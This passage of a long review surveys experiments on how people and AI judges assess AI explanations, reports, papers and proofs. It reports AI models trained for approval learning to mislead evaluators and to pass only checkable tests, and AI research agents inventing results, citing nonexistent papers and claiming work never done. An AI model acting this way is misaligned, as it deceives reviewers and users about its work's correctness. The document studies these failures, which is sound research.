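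| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the passages, and they needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people who had seen no evidence. Many said that the explanation had looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic.

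Whether explanations help overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. If a is the share of the model's verdicts that are correct, readers of the explanation are right 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) of the time and readers of the passages 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a). The two are equal when a is about 70%. If the model were right 95% of the time and readers behaved the same way, accuracy would be 84% with the explanation and 78% with the passages. Better models could make explanations more useful on average while readers still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts.

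Each group in this experiment had only 16 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop from 87% to 35% is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation using a newer model, DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. The 125 participants, all high school graduates, each judged four correct and four wrong answers to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

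The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The false positive rate appears in the table as "Wrong answers accepted".

| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
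| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only weakly support this. The group without explanations had the highest false trust, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge. Participants who saw the reasoning trace accepted more correct answers than that group and no more wrong ones, so the trace may have helped them a little.

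The differences in how many wrong answers people accepted could also be due to chance. Each figure in that column comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the largest difference is 11 points.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they said a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In those cases they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgments were right. Participants rated the separately written argument most helpful, although a different model had written it afterwards and it could not show how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer.

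Both experiments suggest that people accept fewer wrong answers when they see arguments for both sides rather than one, though the evidence from Si and colleagues is stronger. In their experiment, however, accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on claims where the one-sided explanation would have been right, because ChatGPT could often argue convincingly for the wrong side too.

### Contradictions and sources as warnings

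In the study by Si and colleagues, people sometimes judged a claim correctly even though ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. In about 41% of these cases, they said they rejected the explanation because it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx.

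A larger, preregistered experiment produced similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants had help from an AI model that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

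Explanations made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, as Si and colleagues had found. Links to sources made people more likely to follow correct answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. Three of the study's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, which the AI models had produced unprompted. People followed these wrong answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations, or even with no explanation.

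Incoherence was therefore a useful warning, and readers acted on it. But the other nine explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction. If readers would otherwise accept all 12 wrong answers equally often, always rejecting the three contradictory ones would reduce the number of wrong answers they accept by only a quarter. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been less plausible for other reasons.

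Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the person ended up agreeing with it. One question asked how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if someone put one grain on the first square and doubled the amount on each following square. ChatGPT based its calculation on the wrong board size. The participant accepted the answer at first and discovered the error only by checking sources. Like the distance in the bus report, the wrong board size created no contradiction that a reader could notice.

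Checking sources did not always help. Participants checked them in 30 cases, and in four of those they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

### Training a model on approval

If readers reject answers that contradict themselves, training for approval could teach a model to avoid contradictions without making its answers more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training for approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgments. They trained small models this way, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which.

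One task used questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of users of ChatbotArena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. The answers treated as correct came from several people who had answered the questions without a time limit.

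The other task was to write programs for difficult coding problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. During training, however, the model's program only had to pass the two easiest for the model to earn its reward. The researchers chose this rule because, in a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

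The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers about the passages. These evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments. The table shows results from 250 questions for each task.

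| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, ChatbotArena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in approval** | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| **Change in correctness** | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| **Evaluators' error rate, before and after** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **False positive rate, before and after** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

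After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates before and after training show how people judged wrong answers to the same questions.

Lack of effort does not explain these results. Evaluators used the full three minutes for the passages both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people don't explain the results either.

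On the passages, greater coherence seems to be part of why the model's wrong answers persuaded evaluators more after training. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wen and colleagues based these explanations on examples and evaluators' comments, and did not measure how much each feature contributed.

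The programs became harder to read, so coherence and fluency can't explain why people approved more of them. Evaluators struggled to follow the code and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first one. In both tasks, the models improved on what the evaluators could check.

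Confident wording may also win approval. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that an answer's assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people perceived in it. Wen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive. Steyvers and colleagues found that the phrase "I am sure" had a similar effect on people's confidence in an answer.

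### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later examined the code and reran part of the experiment. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports serious problems with how Wen and colleagues had trained the passage models. During training, the model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o classified between 86% and 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received no passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument.

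A model in this position can rarely work out the right answer, and its reward model can't identify one, but the model can still learn to sound right. In the rerun, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time instead of choosing between the answers.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the ChatbotArena version with a newer model, prompted it to reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passages.

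They did not ask people to judge the new answers. Their result shows that training for approval can improve accuracy when the model and its judge both have the evidence. It does not show whether the remaining wrong answers would be more or less convincing. They did not retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code. They accept that rewarding a model for approval gives it an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

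Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators often can't check long sources either. The criticism of the study's realism is still fair, because the original paper did not describe the shortened passages and presented the training as standard practice.

The human results are still informative, because evaluators accepted far more of the trained model's wrong answers even though they had the passages that the reward model lacked. The experiment is best understood as a test of what happens when a model learns from a judge who, like the city official, cannot check its claims. But the official's AI model may well have been able to find the right distance, while the original passage model usually could not find the right answer.

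### Training on checkable answers

Wen and colleagues also trained models for correctness. They rewarded the passage model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. They had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness increased, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with training for approval. Evaluators often found the passage model's explanations unconvincing and chose "not sure", because the training had rewarded only the answer. With the programs, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to correctness.

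AI developers now use this kind of training heavily, particularly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers. It removes much of the incentive to please a judge who can't tell whether an answer is correct. But it requires an answer key, which commissioned reports usually lack. A developer could reward a model for correct answers to thousands of physics problems and still have to judge its advice about buses by someone's impression of it.

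### From short answers to long reports

The effect of length is the hardest result to apply to long work. The long explanations in the Steyvers experiment were typically about 100 words, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their findings extend to longer answers to open-ended questions. A reader who becomes more confident when an explanation grows from 30 words to 100 might get tired, rather than more confident, when a report grows from 20 pages to 30.

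Most participants also had little other information to judge by. Steyvers and colleagues told participants who judged trivia answers not to look anything up, and Kim and colleagues asked people not to do their own searches. Many of the questions were difficult for people without specialist knowledge. Professional reviewers who know the subject and can consult other sources should depend less on the explanation.

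In other ways, a long report is harder to judge. Participants knew exactly which answer to question, but a reader of the bus report does not. Participants also often missed contradictions between statements only a few sentences apart, and in a long report such statements may be 15 pages apart.

The passage task is the closest of these experiments to reviewing a report, because evaluators had to check an argument against a long source containing the evidence. It resembles giving the official the bus report and the transit agency's records, but only three minutes to read them. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so the study doesn't show how many of the wrong answers their evaluators would have accepted given a whole afternoon.

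## Experts judging AI reports, papers and proofs

Most of the evaluators in those experiments were not specialists, and they had only minutes for each answer. A city that could afford it might send the bus report to a transport economist, who would know roughly how far a city bus drives in a year. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers asked professionals to judge full-length AI work in their own fields, including legal judgments, research papers and mathematical proofs, and the professionals rejected much of it.

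None of these researchers compared a more coherent and a less coherent version of the same flawed work, so the studies show what experts caught and sometimes what they missed, but do not isolate the effect of coherence. In most of the studies, the experts' verdict is also the ground truth, so an error that every expert missed counts as correct work.

### Three legal judgments

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it must pass a test of 50 questions and then write a judgment on a set case in two hours. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three AI models for the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. The official jury marked the models' judgments by the same standards as human candidates' judgments. A pass required 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

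| Jury's marks | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structure of the judgment (of 20)** | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| **Flow of the reasoning (of 10)** | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Language (of 10)** | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **Use of legal provisions (of 30)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Analysis of the facts (of 30)** | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| **Total** | 37 | 30 | 8 |

GPT-4.1 scored 32 of the 40 points for structure, flow and language, but only 5 of the 60 for law and facts. Someone who judged its work mainly by structure and style would have thought it a good candidate. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments looked valid at first glance, even to the jury. Closer reading showed that GPT-4.1 had named the wrong kind of panel and relied on irrelevant precedents, Claude had cited articles of law that do not exist, and Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal.

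The paper mentions the jury's first impression, but nobody recorded it as a score, so the exam gives no false positive rate for a quick reading. After a careful reading, the jury passed none of the three. Its members had a marking scheme and were looking for faults, whereas a lawyer who asks a model for a draft at the end of a long day may not be.

Incoherence also helped the jury by alerting it to possible errors. In written comments, the jury complained of contradictions and hard-to-follow reasoning, even in the judgment GPT-4.1 wrote, though this seems inconsistent with the 7 points for flow. These models are now several generations old. A newer model that contradicted itself less would not give the jury that warning, even if it got the law wrong.

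### Research papers with their logs attached

FARS is an automated system that chooses a question in AI research, plans and runs the experiments, and writes a short paper without human help. In its first public run, it produced 166 papers for about $1,120 each. Tang, Sun and colleagues, who built the system, then recruited volunteers to review the papers (*FARS*, 2026). Fifty-five people, from a pool mainly of PhD students with reviewing experience, wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers, and the other 26 papers had no reviewer.

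Besides each paper, the reviewers could open its code, experiment logs and raw data, and they were instructed to check the paper's claims against these. They rated papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average was 3.17, and nobody gave a paper more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviewers.

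Reviewers also scored separate qualities from 1 to 4, giving averages of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. The papers were evidently better written than researched, and most reviewers could tell. Overall ratings correlated most strongly with contribution (0.74), then soundness (0.65) and presentation (0.45). The correlation with presentation is still substantial. Better studies may also have been better presented, or good presentation may have made reviewers more generous, and there is no way to separate these explanations using the reviews.

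Reviewers recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 of the reviews, which covered 39 papers. The most serious were methods that the code did not contain, results that nobody could trace to the logs, and references to papers that do not exist. Thirty-seven reviews mentioned contradictions within a paper that were visible without the logs, such as a number in the abstract that did not match the one in a table.

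Reviewers recorded violations much more often in papers they rated badly, in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0 and 2.0% of those that gave a 6. A reviewer who discovers invented results will naturally give a low rating, so this difference does not establish that the papers that impressed reviewers were honest. Reviewers who liked a paper may also have searched its logs less thoroughly, much as Emerson's reviewers found fewer errors in the trial report with a positive result.

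There are signs that reviewers missed violations. Since 47 reviews covered 39 papers, at least 31 of those papers had only one reviewer who recorded a violation. Some of them had no other reviewer. But about two-thirds of all the reviewed papers had two or three, so in many cases a second person with access to the same logs probably recorded nothing. (That person may have noticed the problem and listed it as an ordinary weakness.)

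Tang and colleagues argue that reviewers would have missed the most serious violations if they had seen only the text. That is plausible, because a reader can't tell from a paper that its numbers are missing from the logs. However, every reviewer had the logs, so the study had no text-only group for comparison. For three-quarters of the reviews, reviewers also disclosed some help from an AI model, mostly for polishing and summarising.

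Later systems have the same problem. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents by having each write 15 follow-ups to existing science papers. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, had 11 of its 15 papers pass, while six agents had none pass. An AI judge graded the papers against conditions that scientists had set, so the result shows how common such faults are but not whether a human reader would notice them.

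### Reviewers who already knew the question

A reviewer usually has a few hours for a question that the authors have studied for months. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reversed this. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use. Then they asked the researchers who had written those papers to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

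The authors rejected both papers, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and were confident in their verdicts. They found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, found little, and presented this as a substantive result. The authors also complained of "dense, unclear writing" and rated the papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity.

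This is good evidence that AI research can fail to impress people who know the subject. It is weaker evidence that experts can recognize poor research when it is well written, because these papers were not very polished. Unclear writing and poor research occurred together, as a reader used to human authors would expect, so coherence would have been a useful cue. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without ever receiving an acceptance. They mostly responded to the rejections by adding caveats, which probably did not make the papers easier to read.

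The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI agent had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They repeated the experiment on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures.

AI-written papers have done better in blind review. In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Acceptance also doesn't establish that a paper is correct. A more informative test would be to send the same AI-written papers to both blind reviewers and people who had already worked on the question.

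METR's staff design evaluations as part of their job, so they were in a similar position to those authors when they judged AI-designed ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

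Usefulness is a stricter standard than correctness, because an evaluation can be sound and clearly described without measuring anything METR needs to know. The verdict shows that presentation did not persuade these experts, but not how often they would accept a design with a hidden flaw.

### Refereeing proofs

Mathematicians agree more than most professionals do about what counts as an error. In a project called First Proof, they test AI systems on research problems that someone has solved but not yet published. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten such problems to four AI systems and received 39 solutions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and every solution received at least two reports.

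The editors tried to keep presentation from affecting the verdict. A correct and comprehensible proof had to pass, however bad its exposition or citations. A proof with a gap still passed, with minor revisions, if the referees would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to repair the gap without checking the repair themselves.

Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. On a problem about random processes, one system impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human solution. On a geometry problem, no system made substantial progress.

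Many of the referees said that the AI proofs tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and rush through the hardest ones. In some, a key claim was said to follow from "standard arguments", while others cited papers that did not contain the result. By contrast, Klowden and Tao describe a good human proof as one that explains how it overcomes the main difficulty. Detail in the routine parts can give a false impression of care. If all the errors in a ten-page proof are on one page, a reader who checks three pages at random will miss them 70% of the time. The referees did better because they knew where to expect the difficulty.

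A later project makes the results look worse than they were. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues built a benchmark for AI proof checkers from 16 of the 39 solutions. Thirteen of the 16 (81%) were flawed, but the 16 were not chosen to represent all 39. The researchers first removed every solution by one system because its proofs contained so many errors. From the remaining 29 or 30, they kept only those that every referee thought needed major revisions or every referee thought essentially flawless. This excluded proofs that passed with minor revisions and those on which referees disagreed. The first step probably lowered the share of flawed proofs, and the second probably raised it.

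The 13 flawed proofs contained 24 distinct errors, an average of fewer than two each. A referee might therefore have had only one chance to reach the right verdict, while the BMJ's reviewers had nine. In one proof, the error is a sentence near the end of an argument. The sentence describes the final relation as "precisely the asserted reversal" and reads like the completion of the proof, but no calculation supports it.

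For the third batch, in October 2026, a blank page scored zero, and referees could give a wrong proof a negative score for wasting their time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), ProofCouncil passed on nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on seven. The other three systems passed on four, three and none. The problems and the scoring had both changed since June, so comparing the batches does not measure progress.

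As the systems improve, their success rates become less useful for judging the referees. Someone who accepted every ProofCouncil solution without reading it would have agreed with the panel nine times out of ten. To find out whether referees can still detect errors, researchers would need to look separately at the flawed proofs, and there may soon be very few of those unless someone plants them.

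On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal model, in subjects ranging from geometry to quantum information. The model also wrote formal versions of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and these proved all ten principal results. The formal proofs provide unusually firm ground truth. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviews of the written proofs and found no remaining confirmed substantive error.

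One reviewer at first thought that a condition in the proof on quantum information was the wrong way round. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original page.

The two reviewers of another chapter disagreed. One asked for minor revisions. The other found no false statements but asked for major revisions because some steps were too compressed to check. Both positions are compatible with the Lean proof, since a formal check can establish a theorem even when the written argument for it is incomplete or hard to read.

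These reviews give some evidence of how experts treat correct work, but they can't show how often experts accept flawed work, because all ten results were correct. The reviews varied in depth, and three of the ten chapters had only one review. Some of the best human evidence for the results came from mathematicians who used them. One proved a stronger version of a result about the difficulty of certain computations, and others adapted a construction from group theory to produce new examples.

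In the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October, a wrong sign made an incorrect proof look right. The August case was the reverse, with a dropped bar making a correct proof look wrong. The surrounding argument can read equally well in both cases, so someone had to notice a single symbol to judge either proof correctly.

Three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, were withdrawn. That figure counts only errors found almost immediately, since no group of referees could have read the other 719 within a day, so it is not an error rate. Other mistakes can take longer to find. Sienicki and Sienicki mention that one of OpenAI's attempts at an earlier batch of First Proof problems seemed likely to be correct until experts and other readers criticised it.

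Human mathematicians make such mistakes too. Barkallah and colleagues easily found 100 papers posted between 2023 and 2025 whose authors later acknowledged an error in a lemma or theorem. One author said the error left it unclear whether the main result was true.

### How well experts agree

A referee who rejects a proof can point to the false step, and other mathematicians can look at it. But experts who judge a report often give only a score, and another expert might have given a different one.

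Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked two experts to rate 21 AI-written analyses from 1 to 7. Each analysis set out how to predict which lung-cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. The experts did not know which model had written each analysis, or whether the model had used the package of research instructions being tested. Analyses written with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average. But the two experts' scores for the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, which is more than the effect of the package.

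The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the pieces of work:

agreement = variance between works / (variance between works + variance between raters + remaining variance)

A value of 1 means the scores differ only because the works do, and 0 means none of the variance in scores comes from differences between the works. The experts' agreement about overall quality was −0.15. A share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be, because researchers calculate the variance between works by subtracting the noise from the total.

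Suppose two experts give every report either a 5 or a 6, and each gives a 6 to exactly the reports the other gives a 5. Their scores never differ by more than one point, yet their measured agreement is negative. The disagreement here was probably milder. Yao and colleagues note that negative values can arise in small samples when the works differ little in quality. The result means that the two experts' scores didn't help decide which analyses were better, but it doesn't show that the experts had opposite standards. Nobody checked whether the proposed genes were biologically valid, so there was no ground truth for judging the analyses either.

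The same study comes closest in this group to providing evidence about coherence. With one model, Kimi K2.6, the instructions raised non-expert reviewers' ratings by 1.68 points but did not change experts' ratings at all. The researchers suggest that the analyses became better organised and easier to read while their scientific problems remained. That would fit the idea that polish impresses non-experts more than experts. But the comparison involves only three analyses, and the instructions could have changed their content as well as their organisation.

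In 2021, two committees reviewed the same submissions to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. Tang and colleagues cite this experiment to argue that disagreement among the FARS reviewers was normal. For FARS papers with more than one review, the highest and lowest ratings were 2.0 points apart on average.

The two-point average gap between reviewers shows only slight agreement, because they used only the ratings 0, 2, 4 and 6 on the ten-point scale. Random ratings in the same overall proportions would have differed by about 2.3 points on average. One reviewer's rating therefore gives a little information about a paper, but it would be unwise to rely on it. The average across 282 reviews is more reliable, and it supports the conclusion that most of the papers were weak.

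Many papers that use human ratings don't report enough for readers to tell how reliable the ratings are. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people had judged long AI-written text. They looked for 20 details, such as the number of raters, the instructions the raters received and how much they agreed. They thought most studies should report 15 or 16 of these, but more than half reported seven or fewer. Only about half included the instructions. Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported how well the raters agreed. No paper justified its number of texts with a calculation of how many were needed to detect a difference.

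Some of these researchers may have measured agreement without reporting it. But if a paper doesn't identify its raters, readers can't tell whether they were specialists or the authors' students. Half of the 284 papers also used AI judges, and researchers increasingly use human ratings to test whether such judges are accurate. If two experts disagree about which of 21 analyses are better, an AI judge that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

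## AI models as judges of long work

A city that can't afford a transport economist could ask a second AI model to review the bus report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of a detailed AI evaluation of a long research report at $0.50 to $1. The AI judge also wouldn't get tired by page 19. It is less clear whether it would notice the wrong distance in the report, because most researchers have tested AI judges on how well they agree with human experts, and an expert who only reads the report can miss that error too.

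### How an AI judge works

An AI judge receives the original request, the text to judge, and instructions on the form of the verdict. Researchers may add a rubric, or reference material such as a known answer or an expert's report on the same question. The judge usually writes a short explanation before its verdict. It may give a single report a mark (pointwise scoring), choose the better of two (pairwise comparison), or put several in order (listwise ranking).

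Researchers often compute agreement by turning marks and rankings into pairs. Suppose experts give four bus reports 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the judge gives them 9, 7, 8 and 6. The judge and the experts agree on the order of five of the six possible pairs, differing only on the second and third reports, so the judge's accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Kendall's rank correlation subtracts the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divides by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates the two sets of ranks, is 0.8.

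None of the three measures reflects how high the marks are. A judge that gave every report three points more than the experts did would agree with them perfectly on all three, even if it passed reports that they would fail. Such a judge would be of little use to the city, which has one report and needs to know whether it is good enough.

### LongJudgeBench

Earlier collections for testing AI judges mostly contained texts of a few hundred tokens. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, assembled 1,944 judging tasks with texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words. They tested eight judges under four conditions: with no help, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both. Mean accuracy across the 32 set-ups was 0.56, while random guessing would give about 0.5. The best set-up, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with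 reference material, reached 0.67.

The table gives the average accuracy of the eight judges on each kind of text.

| What the judge assessed | No help | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether a final answer was correct** | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| **Research reports, plain text** | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| **Research reports, original layout** | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| **Scientific surveys, structure** | 55% | 62% | 61% |
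| **Scientific surveys, content** | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| **Medical reviews, depth of insight** | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| **Creative writing** | 58% | 58% | None available |

Only the first row measures correctness. The judges read a long solution to a problem and decided whether its final answer was right. Without help they did little better than guessing, although these were difficult cases on which strong models had disagreed. They were much more accurate when given the right answer. In the other rows that have a reference, the reference raised accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. An answer key helps much more when the judge has a single answer to compare than when it has to weigh a whole report.

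The other rows measure agreement with people, which is a different skill. Without help, GPT-5.2 was the best judge of final answers, at 71%, but its average accuracy across all the tasks was the second lowest of the eight judges. The people whose verdicts it failed to match were often assessing something other than correctness. For the reports in their original layout, annotators marked structure, presentation and bias, and did not check every fact, so they might have given the bus report a high mark. Experts also disagree with one another about long work, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them.

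Some low scores have more mundane causes. Chen and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong if the text was too long for the judge or if the judge refused the task, which sometimes happened with questions about criminal law. Several judges were also inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the medical reviews in each pair, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 56% of the pairs by choosing the review in the same position as before.

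Longer texts were not always harder to judge. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without help. For the final answers, the surveys and the reports in their original layout, accuracy generally fell as texts got longer. For the plain-text reports, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group, and for creative writing, some judges did better on longer texts.

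In one case, Qwen3-Max gave 9.26, apparently out of ten, to a report that barely addressed the question, while the human score was 5.87. The user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst in the chemistry program Gaussian. The difficulty was how to handle the field's direction without knowing how the molecule would be oriented. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, but only a few sentences dealt with this difficulty. Most of the rest covered Gaussian's commands, another program and general background.

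Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge mistook broad coverage for a substantive answer. That is plausible, but the judge may simply score all reports higher than people do. Its score was 3.39 points above the human score in this example. In their other example, the report described the wrong streaming technology, and Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85 where the human score was 5.37, a gap of 3.48 points. A judge that scored every report about three and a half points higher than people do would produce both gaps and still rank reports correctly. Its scores for reports that people liked would help show whether this is the explanation.

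The newest OpenAI judge in this test was GPT-5.2, and AI developers have released stronger models since. The low averages are therefore weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

### Formatting and length

The chemistry report was weak in content, so it can't show how judges respond to presentation alone. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five AI judges compared pairs of short answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. Soumik scored each judge as the share of pairs in which it preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose, and showed each pair in both orders so that position could not explain the result.

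Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3 +0.40. Only GPT-4o was close to neutral, at +0.10.

People might also prefer formatted answers, and for good reason. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, with the order shuffled. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With only 60 human choices, the 57% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the gap is convincing for the judges near 97% but doubtful for the one at 73%. The two people also agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

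The preference depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted version of every mathematics answer but showed no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use, as Soumik suggests, so some of this preference could be reasonable. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered Claude's score to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to +0.60.

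Judges differed more about length. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, written to add no new facts and typically almost three times as long. On the same kind of scale, Llama scored +0.44 in favour of the longer answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When Soumik instead cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. All the judges therefore favoured more complete answers, but Llama and Gemini also favoured padding.

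Soumik ran these tests in the spring of 2025 on answers far shorter than a report. The results also concern presentation more than coherence, because adding headings changes how a text looks more than how well its parts fit together.

### Missing steps in an argument

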